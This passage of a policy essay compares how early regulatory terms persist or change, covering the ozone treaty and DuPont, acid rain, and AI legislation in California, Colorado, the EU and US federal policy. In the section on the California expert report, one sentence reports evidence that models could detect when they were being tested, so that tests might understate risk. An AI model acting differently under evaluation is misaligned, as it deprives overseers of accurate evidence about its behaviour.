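Congress kept the programme going after 1990 and required it to report on the costs, benefits and effectiveness of the new controls, according to NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress*. Those reports were favourable. The White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health* says that power stations cut emissions by far more than the law required, at a fraction of the predicted cost. The Clean Air Task Force, a campaign group, argued that the cuts were still too small. Its *Unfinished Business* predicted that nearly 100,000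 Canadian lakes would suffer damage even after full compliance. The low cost and the continuing damage were both reasons to lower the cap on emissions, but Congress had written the cap into the statute, so a report could not change it.

### The CFC producers before 1986

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

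DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), had more than half of American capacity. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's Money in the Air* that it joined other companies in paying $3 million to $5 million for academic research and asked legislators to wait two or three years for the results. It also pledged to stop making the chemicals "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". This pledge was stronger than the tobacco companies' joint statement of 1954, which had promised research but not action on the results. However, the pledge did not specify who would decide which research was credible.

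Some customers and governments did not wait to act. Johnson Wax gave up CFC aerosols in 1975, Oregon banned them, and US federal agencies began phasing out most of the rest. Most European governments did less.

After the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend its rules beyond aerosols. DuPont and other companies formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose this. In 1981, an industry assessment submitted to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) reported that new findings in chemistry had lowered the predicted loss from about 10% to about 6% within a year. By 1983 the academy's estimate was 2% to 4%, and a request for more research is reasonable when estimates change that much.

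But while everyone waited to learn more about ozone, DuPont largely stopped working on replacements for CFCs. It had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner (2005) in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, and abandoned this work in the early 1980s. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, attributes this to the lack of political pressure under President Reagan. The company's chairman later wrote that the substitutes could never compete on price while CFCs were available. The two explanations are much the same, since without a rule there was no market for a more expensive chemical.

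DuPont changed its position in September 1986, just after the Alliance did. It explained that it had favoured waiting because any ozone loss would be gradual and researchers seemed likely to find answers fairly soon. By 1986, however, CFC production had returned to its mid-1970s peak and was growing, and the company thought some answers could take decades. It therefore supported a worldwide limit on emissions "while science continues to work", though it still saw no immediate danger. DuPont now treated the uncertainty it had cited against controls as a reason to support them, consistent with the economists' argument about option value that slow learning makes waiting less attractive.

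### A treaty that governments could tighten

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and researchers were still arguing about its cause when governments met in Montreal in September 1987. Two months earlier, UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) had left much of the treaty open, including whether to allow eight or ten years for a 50% cut and whether a majority vote could bind countries that disagreed. But the clause on scientific reviews was already close to its final form. The promise of a review probably made it easier for governments to accept numbers that nobody could fully justify.

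The final text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) required countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of those levels from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The last cut would go ahead unless a two-thirds majority of countries, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to cancel it. By contrast, a deadlock in most other disputes over new technology, such as the one over the writers' contract in 2007, left the old terms in place.

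From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol had to assess its controls at least every four years, with the help of expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. They could then tighten the limits on any listed chemical without a new treaty. If they failed to reach a consensus, they could decide by a two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption. The decision bound every member, usually six months after formal notice. Adding a chemical to the list was slower because it required an amendment, which each country had to ratify. By July 1993, 65 countries had ratified the 1990 amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

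Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so a producer that stayed out would lose customers. Developing countries that used only small amounts of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply.

The evidence became much stronger soon after the signing. Aircraft measurements linked chlorine to the Antarctic hole, and in March 1988 the international Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), which combined the findings of the first expert panels, included a complete phase-out among its options. Governments adopted a phase-out in London the next year and moved the deadline forward in Copenhagen in 1992.

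| Decision | Cuts in the main CFCs from 1986 levels, industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | Freeze from July 1989, 20% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996, except for essential uses |

The London dates come from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), and the Copenhagen dates from a later consolidated text, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). In London the members also agreed to meet again in 1992 for a review "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". By 1998, when the original treaty would have halved CFC use, industrial countries had been under an almost complete ban for two years. Projections suggest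 that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, according to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*.

### Did DuPont back controls because it stood to gain?

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's commercial interests did much to shape the treaty. The two most common CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and their inflation-adjusted price had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with only a few large companies able to make them. It planned to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, close relatives that do less damage to ozone. At five times the price, 40% of the volume would bring in twice the revenue, though not twice the profit, because substitutes cost more to make. European producers suspected that DuPont had already made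 a technical breakthrough.

In March 1988 DuPont still expected at least five more years of safety tests on its main substitute for CFCs in refrigeration, and it had just found that a promising new solvent was highly toxic to laboratory animals. Joseph Steed, its environmental manager, said "there aren't any guarantees" in the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

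The timing is a bigger problem for the claim. CFC margins were already poor in 1980, and DuPont's scientists had identified several possible substitutes by then, yet the company fought the EPA's proposal. By 1986 the company faced a much greater threat of regulation at home. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating, and Steed and the head of the Alliance thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. American producers had already lost about 20% of the world market because of the aerosol phase-out, while their European rivals kept selling, and a treaty would at least bind those rivals too.

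Fear of a domestic rule explains when DuPont changed its position better than hope of profit does, though the prospect of profit helps explain why it did not fight harder. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves give weight to the ozone hole and the regulatory threat as well as profit. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA was asking for ten.

In March 1988, less than a week after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, DuPont's senior managers decided to stop making CFCs. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas set the end of the century as the target and urged governments to begin the treaty's assessments immediately. A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effect that week. This may be true, but the managers had understood the commercial prospects since 1986 and had little need to discuss them again.

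The gains were also less certain than they had seemed. Congress taxed windfall profits on CFCs and voted to limit HCFCs. Electronics companies, which had bought DuPont's most profitable CFC, switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to make circuit boards that needed no cleaning.

### Why revision was easy

Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production, so governments could negotiate with nearly the whole industry. Those companies could also sell the replacements. CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so even a much more expensive substitute would not trouble most buyers. Falkner argues that technical progress by producers and their customers drove revisions to the CFC limits as much as new science did, because governments tightened the limits once they saw that companies could meet stricter ones.

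The form of the rule also helped, because each limit was a percentage of 1986 consumption that governments could change without renegotiating the rest of the treaty. *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) lists revisions as late as 2018.

Negotiators can write a review date and a simple numerical limit into almost any agreement, but governments are less willing to be bound by a majority vote. Negotiators also can't control whether a harmful product is made by a few companies that also sell the alternative. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted for this reason that the ozone treaty was a good model for climate change, where the costs of action would be concentrated and the benefits widely spread. The power companies in the acid rain dispute had no profitable replacement to sell either.

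The rules for HCFCs suggest how much the producers' interests mattered. Companies had invested heavily in these chemicals, and the Alliance told Congress that they could be used "well into the next century", according to the Multinational Monitor (1990). Under the same treaty, CFCs went from a freeze to an almost complete ban in industrial countries in six and a half years, while HCFCs got 34 years, from a cap in 1996 to zero in 2030. There was a good reason to allow more time, because HCFCs do much less harm and many users would have kept using CFCs without them. But governments' positions also followed their companies' investments. DuPont had invested in both HCFCs and chlorine-free HFCs, while its British rival ICI had moved more decisively to HFCs. According to Falkner, the Europeans, apart from France, then pushed for an earlier end to some of the transitional chemicals, while the Americans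 wanted more time.

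## AI laws, study groups and postponed dates

In 2024 the legislatures of California and Colorado each passed a broad AI bill. California's governor vetoed the bill and asked academics to study the subject, while Colorado's governor signed his state's bill and asked for changes before it took effect. After a veto, companies have no new obligations until legislators pass another bill. A signed law takes effect on its start date unless somebody acts to stop it, so people who want to wait have to win a new decision, as they did in Colorado and the European Union.

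### California's veto and its expert report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage, and to be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

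The tech industry lobbied intensely against the bill, Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. OpenAI also opposed it, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. But in August 2024 Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should probably pass it.

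Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was going.

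When Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill, he announced a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The state's chamber of commerce thanked him for the veto. Its president said in a statement that work on regulating AI was "in its infancy" and that there would be more work on standards the next year (CalChamber, 2024).

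Companies had asked for the veto, but Governor Newsom offered the study. While it ran, California had no special safety duties for the most powerful models, though Newsom had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the month before the veto. Nobody had to act on the findings. Academics wrote the report, but much of their evidence about the latest models came from documents AI companies had published about their own products.

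### Tobacco and the internet as precedents

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended that companies disclose more about their models' risks, that outsiders check those disclosures, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of accidents.

As part of their case, they described how tobacco companies had called for more research while hiding what they knew, and how a weak federal warning had displaced stronger state efforts. They said they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies, many of which had called for transparency and published safety frameworks. They concluded only that a government should not have to rely on a company's own account of its product's dangers.

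Their other main precedent was the internet, whose designers built it for a small community that trusted each other. In 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, infected 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned about such weaknesses for years, but by the time businesses and the public were online, the flaws had become very hard to remove. This is a good example of lock-in in engineering, but it is a weaker guide to law, because a legislature can amend a statute with one vote, while replacing an internet protocol means changing millions of machines that depend on it.

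The evidence of danger grew while the group was working. The group reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and that OpenAI expected its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Evidence also grew that models could detect when they were being tested, which might lead the tests to understate the risk.

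### What changed between the two bills

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares SB 53 with SB 1047, using the text of SB 1047 and an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in annual revenue |
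| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Must describe the company's own approach, which it then has to follow |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
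| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the size threshold | By regulation, every year | By a new law, after annual advice from a state department |

Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first harmful violation would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, and $100 million for one that cost $1 billion. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million for either model, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to the law's main duties.

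SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury, and by then a report is of little use as a warning.

The study clearly influenced the new bill. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) wrote that SB 53 adopts key elements of the experts' report, and the committee cited the tobacco companies' secrecy as a reason for making AI developers publish their risk assessments. But not all the changes came from the report. Bommasani and colleagues had stressed independent evaluation, and an earlier version of SB 53 required audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed this requirement shortly before the final vote to address opponents' concerns. They also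 raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, although the report had cautioned against using company size to decide who is covered.

The new law also did not solve the problem Newsom gave as his main reason for the veto. It still singles out large models, and its revenue test leaves out more developers than SB 1047 would have. In the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed". The duties therefore became weaker over the year even as the evidence of risk became stronger, which looks more like a political compromise than the result of new information.

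California still got binding rules after the study, about a year later than under SB 1047. Most of that bill's duties would have begun in January 2025, and its audits and largest fines a year later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It will also produce evidence, since companies now have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter that the committee quoted, it praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It added that Anthropic and other leading companies already did much of what the bill required. Supporting the bill therefore committed Anthropic to little new work, but the company reasonably argued that without a law, competition might lead companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that Anthropic would still have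 preferred a federal standard and that other AI companies remained divided.

Several trade groups said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that it ignored risky models from small developers. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example and quoted the experts' report in support. They also wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before being penalized. The complaint about small developers is fair, but a bill that covered them would have had many more opponents.

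### Colorado's moving start date

In spring 2024, Colorado governor Jared Polis's administration was among those urging Robert Rodriguez, the state Senate majority leader, to replace his AI bill with a task force to study the issue, according to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Rodriguez refused, even after Connecticut's governor threatened to veto an identical bill there.

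The bill covered "high-risk" AI, the kind that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Companies would have to assess these systems for discrimination, tell people when AI was making such a decision, and let them appeal. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that the Consumer Technology Association and others urged Polis to reject it. He signed it on 17 May, but asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before it was due to take effect in February 2026. A week later, in AFSA's letter *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), business groups thanked him for his concerns and wrote that most of their own "remain unaddressed".

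Colorado then had both a law and a task force. The task force's report was due by 1 February 2025, according to Plural Policy's *HB 24-1468*. It met six times and heard from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, several trade groups, and civil liberties and consumer organisations. Its members came from both sides, so neither controlled the evidence.

In its *Report and Recommendations* (2025), the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force mainly recommended that discussions continue. Members agreed on a few relatively minor changes but could make no substantive recommendation on the hardest questions, such as whether developers should have a legal duty of care, which small businesses to exempt, and whether companies should get a chance to fix a violation before the state acts. Six more meetings would probably not have settled these questions, because members disagreed about who should bear the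 cost and the blame when an AI system discriminates.

The legislature then tried and failed to amend the law in its regular 2025 session. A last-minute attempt to postpone it also failed, as The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session that August, where legislators introduced four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists worked on them, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*.

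On Sunday 24 August, leading Democrats thought they had the outline of a deal. By Monday morning it was falling apart, mainly over how much liability developers and the companies using their systems should bear for discrimination, The Colorado Sun reported. One lawmaker blamed the tech industry for rejecting the compromise overnight, according to the Alamosa Citizen. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the deal "fell short" and that the state could now write clearer rules. Rodriguez turned his bill into a simple delay. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025) gives the new start date as 30 June 2026, five months later than the original.

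The approaching start date should have put pressure on the companies to compromise, but legislators could relieve that pressure just by postponing the date, without agreeing on anything else.

A working group of legislators and officials from the offices of the governor and attorney general then tried to break the deadlock (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Meanwhile, xAI had challenged the law in federal court. According to Enterprise DNA, a business website, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April 2026, and the US Department of Justice joined the case against the law.

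On 14 May Polis signed a replacement with broad support from both parties. Companies must still tell people when AI plays a part in important decisions, such as those about work, housing and health care. But the new law drops many of the testing and safety duties, as the privacy group EPIC (2026) complained. The 2024 act never took effect, and its replacement is due to start on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Rodriguez, who sponsored both, told CBS News that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

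By October, business groups from technology, banking and other industries were objecting to the new date too because the timetable was tight, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked that the duties begin at least twelve months after the state publishes its final rules. Failing that, he asked for a grace period or a staggered start.

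He had a good practical argument, because the attorney general's office had issued its latest draft on 6 October, less than three months before companies had to comply. The office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but that promise would not bind anyone later. However, if the final rules appeared in December 2026, a twelve-month wait would delay the first effect of a law passed in May 2024 until December 2027. The January date still stood as of 20 November, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

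### Europe waits for technical standards

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, set dates for its rules to take effect in stages. Bans on a few uses of AI applied from February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027.

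In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused. The same month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed to sign a voluntary code on how to comply with the rules for general-purpose models, while Meta declined.

In November 2025 the Commission reversed its position and proposed, in a package called the digital omnibus, that the high-risk duties start only once technical standards and other guidance were ready, or in December 2027 at the latest. For AI in regulated products, the final deadline would be August 2028. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the political agreement EU bodies reached in May 2026 to delay the act among the pressures that led Colorado to rewrite its own law.

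The Commission's main reason for delay was that the European standards bodies were running late with the standards. The act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and secure, for example, but the standards are supposed to spell out how a company can show that it is. Without them, a careful company could spend a lot of money on compliance and still get it wrong. This is a stronger reason for delay than a general claim of uncertainty, because the Commission named the missing information and who was supposed to supply it.

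Digital rights groups objected that people would go longer without protection from faulty or discriminatory systems. Companies also help to write the standards, so they could have delayed the duties by working slowly if the start date had depended entirely on the standards. The final deadlines limit that risk. Each month of delay also adds to the number of exempt systems, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Television series in Hollywood similarly kept the streaming terms under which they began.

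### Federal promises and a bar on state laws

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more joined them in September. They promised to test models before release, guard them against theft, share information about risks and develop ways to label AI-generated content. No regulator could enforce these commitments. The companies intended them to last until regulation covered largely the same issues, but set no date for that.

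President Joe Biden went a little further that October with an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025, after which federal policy on the safety of advanced models relied mostly on developers' promises.

OpenAI's position on AI regulation shifted. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. In March 2025 the company proposed that developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws.

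Two months later the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules. The concern is reasonable, since state legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban in June 2025 and called for a federal transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

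While a study is under way, a legislature can still act on what it learns, or lose patience and act early. The House bill would have taken that power away from the states for a decade, whatever anyone learned about AI in the meantime. Only Congress could have acted, and the bill gave it no reason to. The cigarette labelling law of 1965 blocked states from requiring stronger warnings, but it did at least require a weak federal one.

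Trump continued the effort after the Senate vote. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directing his advisers to draft a federal law to override them. He criticised Colorado's act by name in the order, and in 2026 the department intervened in xAI's case. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and states were still preparing to enforce new AI duties in late November 2026.

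### The duties due in 2027 and 2028

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, according to the California committee. The final law limits them to $1 million, as in California.

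Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In California, SB 1047 would have required such audits from January 2026, and an earlier version of SB 53 from 2030. The companies that persuaded California to drop the audits therefore gained two years without them compared with SB 1047. But because the largest developers also do business in Illinois, they will face audits two years sooner than the earlier version of SB 53 would have required.

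## Whether early terms last, with the cases compared

Colorado's legislature replaced its first AI law before it took effect, while a formula from the mid-1980s very probably still sets what writers earn from a disc. The table compares how long each case's terms lasted and what changed them.

| Case | Offer | Rule meanwhile | First binding terms | Time without revision | What changed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
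| Home video pay | A low rate, no study | Earlier residual terms | Writers' 1.2%, 1973; current formula, 1984–86 | About 12 years, then about 40 | Settlements in the 1980s; nothing since |
| Internet pay, 2007 | Three-year study | The 2004 contract | Rentals, 2001; downloads and streaming, 2008 | Film download rates: about 18 years | Directors revised some terms in 2011 |
| Pay by viewing, 2023 | Three years' access to limited data | Fixed streaming residual | Bonus, September 2023 | Under 3 years | The 2026 contract |
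| AI and writers | Annual meetings | The old contract's definition of a writer | September 2023 | Still in force | The 2026 contract added notice of training licences |
| Cigarette warnings | Industry research committee | No federal warning | January 1966 | Wording: almost 5 years; bar on other pack warnings: 60 | For the wording, an expiry date and pressure from two agencies |
| Children's data online | None; a regulator ran a survey | No specific federal law | 1998 act, in force from 2000 | Age limit: 28 years | The regulator updated other details |
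| Acid rain | Ten-year federal research programme | The existing Clean Air Act | Cap on emissions, 1990 | Cap fixed in the statute | Only Congress could lower it |
| CFCs | Industry-funded research | Limits on aerosols | Montreal treaty, 1987 | Under 3 years | Expert reviews and a decision by members |
| AI in California | Expert study after a veto | No special duties for the largest models | January 2026 | 11 months so far | Nothing yet |
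| AI in Colorado | Task force | A signed law awaiting its start date | Due January 2027 | 2024 act replaced after 2 years, never in force | Lobbying, a delay and a lawsuit |

How early the parties agreed on a term explains little of this variation. Several of these laws and contracts have one part that lasted and another that didn't, although the same people wrote both with the same knowledge. The warning wording on cigarette packs changed while the bar on other pack warnings stayed, the children's privacy law kept its age limit of 13 while its details changed, and streaming residuals kept their basic formula while the price changed. The parts that changed had a date that forced a decision, a regulator with the power to update them, or a number that negotiators could raise without changing other terms.

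### Why changing course gets harder

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Pierson (2000) explains why political arrangements tend to persist. He uses "path dependence" for a process in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one black ball and one red. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final mix could be almost anything, and the first few draws largely decide it. If the first ball is red, the share of red balls rises from a half to two-thirds, but once the urn holds 1,000 balls, another draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

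Economists developed this idea to explain why some technologies beat rivals that may have been better. Pierson borrows four conditions for it from the economist Brian Arthur: high set-up costs, skills that people acquire by using a system, benefits that grow as others adopt it, and people's tendency to back whichever option looks likely to win. Laws and institutions often meet these conditions too. Pierson argues that politics makes reversal even harder. Elected officials face the drawbacks of a change now, while the benefits may arrive under their successors. The people who write a rule may also deliberately make it hard for their opponents to repeal.

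The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that this kind of lock-in matters much. They argue that it is unfair to call a result inefficient if people chose as well as they could with the information they had. They also argue that if a better option is already visible, investors who expect to profit from it will usually pay for the switch. Pierson replies that this kind of correction works much less well in politics, where nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital to build one.

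Pay terms are hard to change for a simpler reason. Raising the home video rate would move money from the studios to the writers without creating a joint gain that could compensate the studios. The formula may persist just because it suits the studios, which would have to agree to replace it.

### How particular terms got stuck

The home video formula shows that the definition of the base can matter more than the rate. Raising the writers' rate from 1.5% to 1.8% increases their payment by a fifth. Applying the same rate to the distributor's whole gross, instead of the 20% that counts as the producer's, would multiply the payment by five. But percentages are easier to compare and campaign about, and in the 1980s the unions won higher ones while accepting the smaller base. The 2008 download formula used the 20% figure again.

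Pattern bargaining made that formula expensive to change, because an increase for one union would have spread to the others. A studio might therefore have refused the writers' claim even if it thought the claim was fair.

Pre-emption can block the governments most likely to try different rules. After the cigarette labelling act of 1965, no state could require a stronger warning on packs and see whether it worked. Congress therefore lost a source of evidence for revising its own warning, and it lost the pressure that comes from states moving ahead.

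Reopening one term can also put all the others in dispute. When the writers asked for more internet and DVD money in 2007, the studios proposed to replace the whole residual system. An economic model in Hart and Moore's *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008) helps explain why such requests are risky. They assume that a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to. If it permits several outcomes, each party feels entitled to the one that is best for it. A party that gets less holds back some of the goodwill that a court can't enforce, which Hart and Moore call "shading". A wedding caterer, for example, might skimp on the ingredients of the cake.

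If a contract allows any price between 9 and 10, the buyer feels entitled to pay 9 and the seller to receive 10, so whatever price they choose, their disappointments add up to 1. Shading destroys value equal to a fraction θ of that total. If θ is 0.5, they lose 0.5 between them. A fixed price avoids this loss, but if the seller's costs rise above that price, a worthwhile sale may not happen.

Changing a fixed price later reopens the argument. In Hart and Moore's "thin end of the wedge" version of the model, a request to change one price lets each side claim the entire value of the relationship. If that value is V, the parties will agree to the change only if they gain at least θV. With V at 100 and θ at 0.1, they would forgo any improvement worth less than 10.

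This resembles what happened in the summer of 2007, but the model assumes that the parties signed their contract in a competitive market, whereas the Hollywood unions and the studios' alliance could bargain only with each other. The difference matters because Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, concluded from an experiment that people accept a contract's terms as legitimate because of the competition that preceded it. Flexible contracts caused significant shading and rigid ones much less, according to the published version by Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011). Even a rigid rate may not settle anyone's sense of what is fair if a union accepted it because it could not afford a longer strike.

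Hart and Moore's model also gives a reason to wait. In one example, a contract fixes a price of 9 or 10, and the market price later turns out to be 4.5 or 15. Either way, one side will feel cheated, so the parties do better to sign nothing and adopt the market price once they know it. Deferring terms therefore makes sense if an undisputed outside price is likely to appear. Internet residuals had no such price in 2007, since the big studios all bargained through the same alliance.

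Section 230 is the clearest case of businesses coming to depend on a rule, since both small forums and large platforms have relied on its protection from liability for three decades. This fits Pierson's argument that a rule becomes harder to abandon as people make commitments based on it.

But such commitments can also favour change. Once chemical companies had invested in substitutes for CFCs, stricter limits on CFCs helped them sell the substitutes. The ozone treaty was path-dependent too, in that each cut made the next one easier. The same companies' investments in HCFCs, which were transitional chemicals, then slowed the HCFC phase-out.

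### Whether expiry dates work

The legal scholar Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that a sunset clause matters because it makes a law lapse unless legislators renew it, and passing any legislation takes a lot of effort. He favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks because the public may overestimate such a risk at first, and legislators will know more by the time they vote again. A lobby that must seek a renewal also has a reason to be honest, since legislators can punish it if they learn it misled them. That would have been useful with the tobacco companies, which withheld much of their evidence.

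Gersen admits that the benefit could disappear if legislators examine a bill less carefully because it is temporary. A common complaint is that they then renew it without much thought. Congress has renewed some temporary laws and let others lapse. It renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, the 2001 counter-terrorism law, and extended a 1998 ban on state taxes on internet access. It let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse, and it renewed the law on independent counsels several times before letting it lapse too.

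Counting every temporary law in one legislature gives a better idea of what usually happens. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) did this for the Israeli parliament in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*, and found that most of the temporary laws he studied had expired. Their share of legislation rose from 3.49% in the first parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth. But his findings challenge the idea that legislators use such laws to experiment and regulate better. Kysar (2011), an American legal scholar, also denies that expiry dates tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

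Texas has reviewed its state agencies under a sunset law since 1977. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews, after which the state abolished 96 agencies and programmes, transferring or merging the work of 54 of them. That is about 16 abolitions for every 100 reviews. This rate slightly misstates the threat of abolition because some reviews cannot lead to it. In the 2024–25 cycle, this was true for nine of the 12 bodies reviewed, according to the commission's *Compliance Report* (2025). The state amends an agency's powers far more often than it abolishes the agency, and 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001 have become law. These are the commission's own figures, but they suggest that a deadline can lead to revision without often leading to abolition. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes the threat of expiry as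 a bargaining tool for legislatures because it makes their veto over an agency credible.

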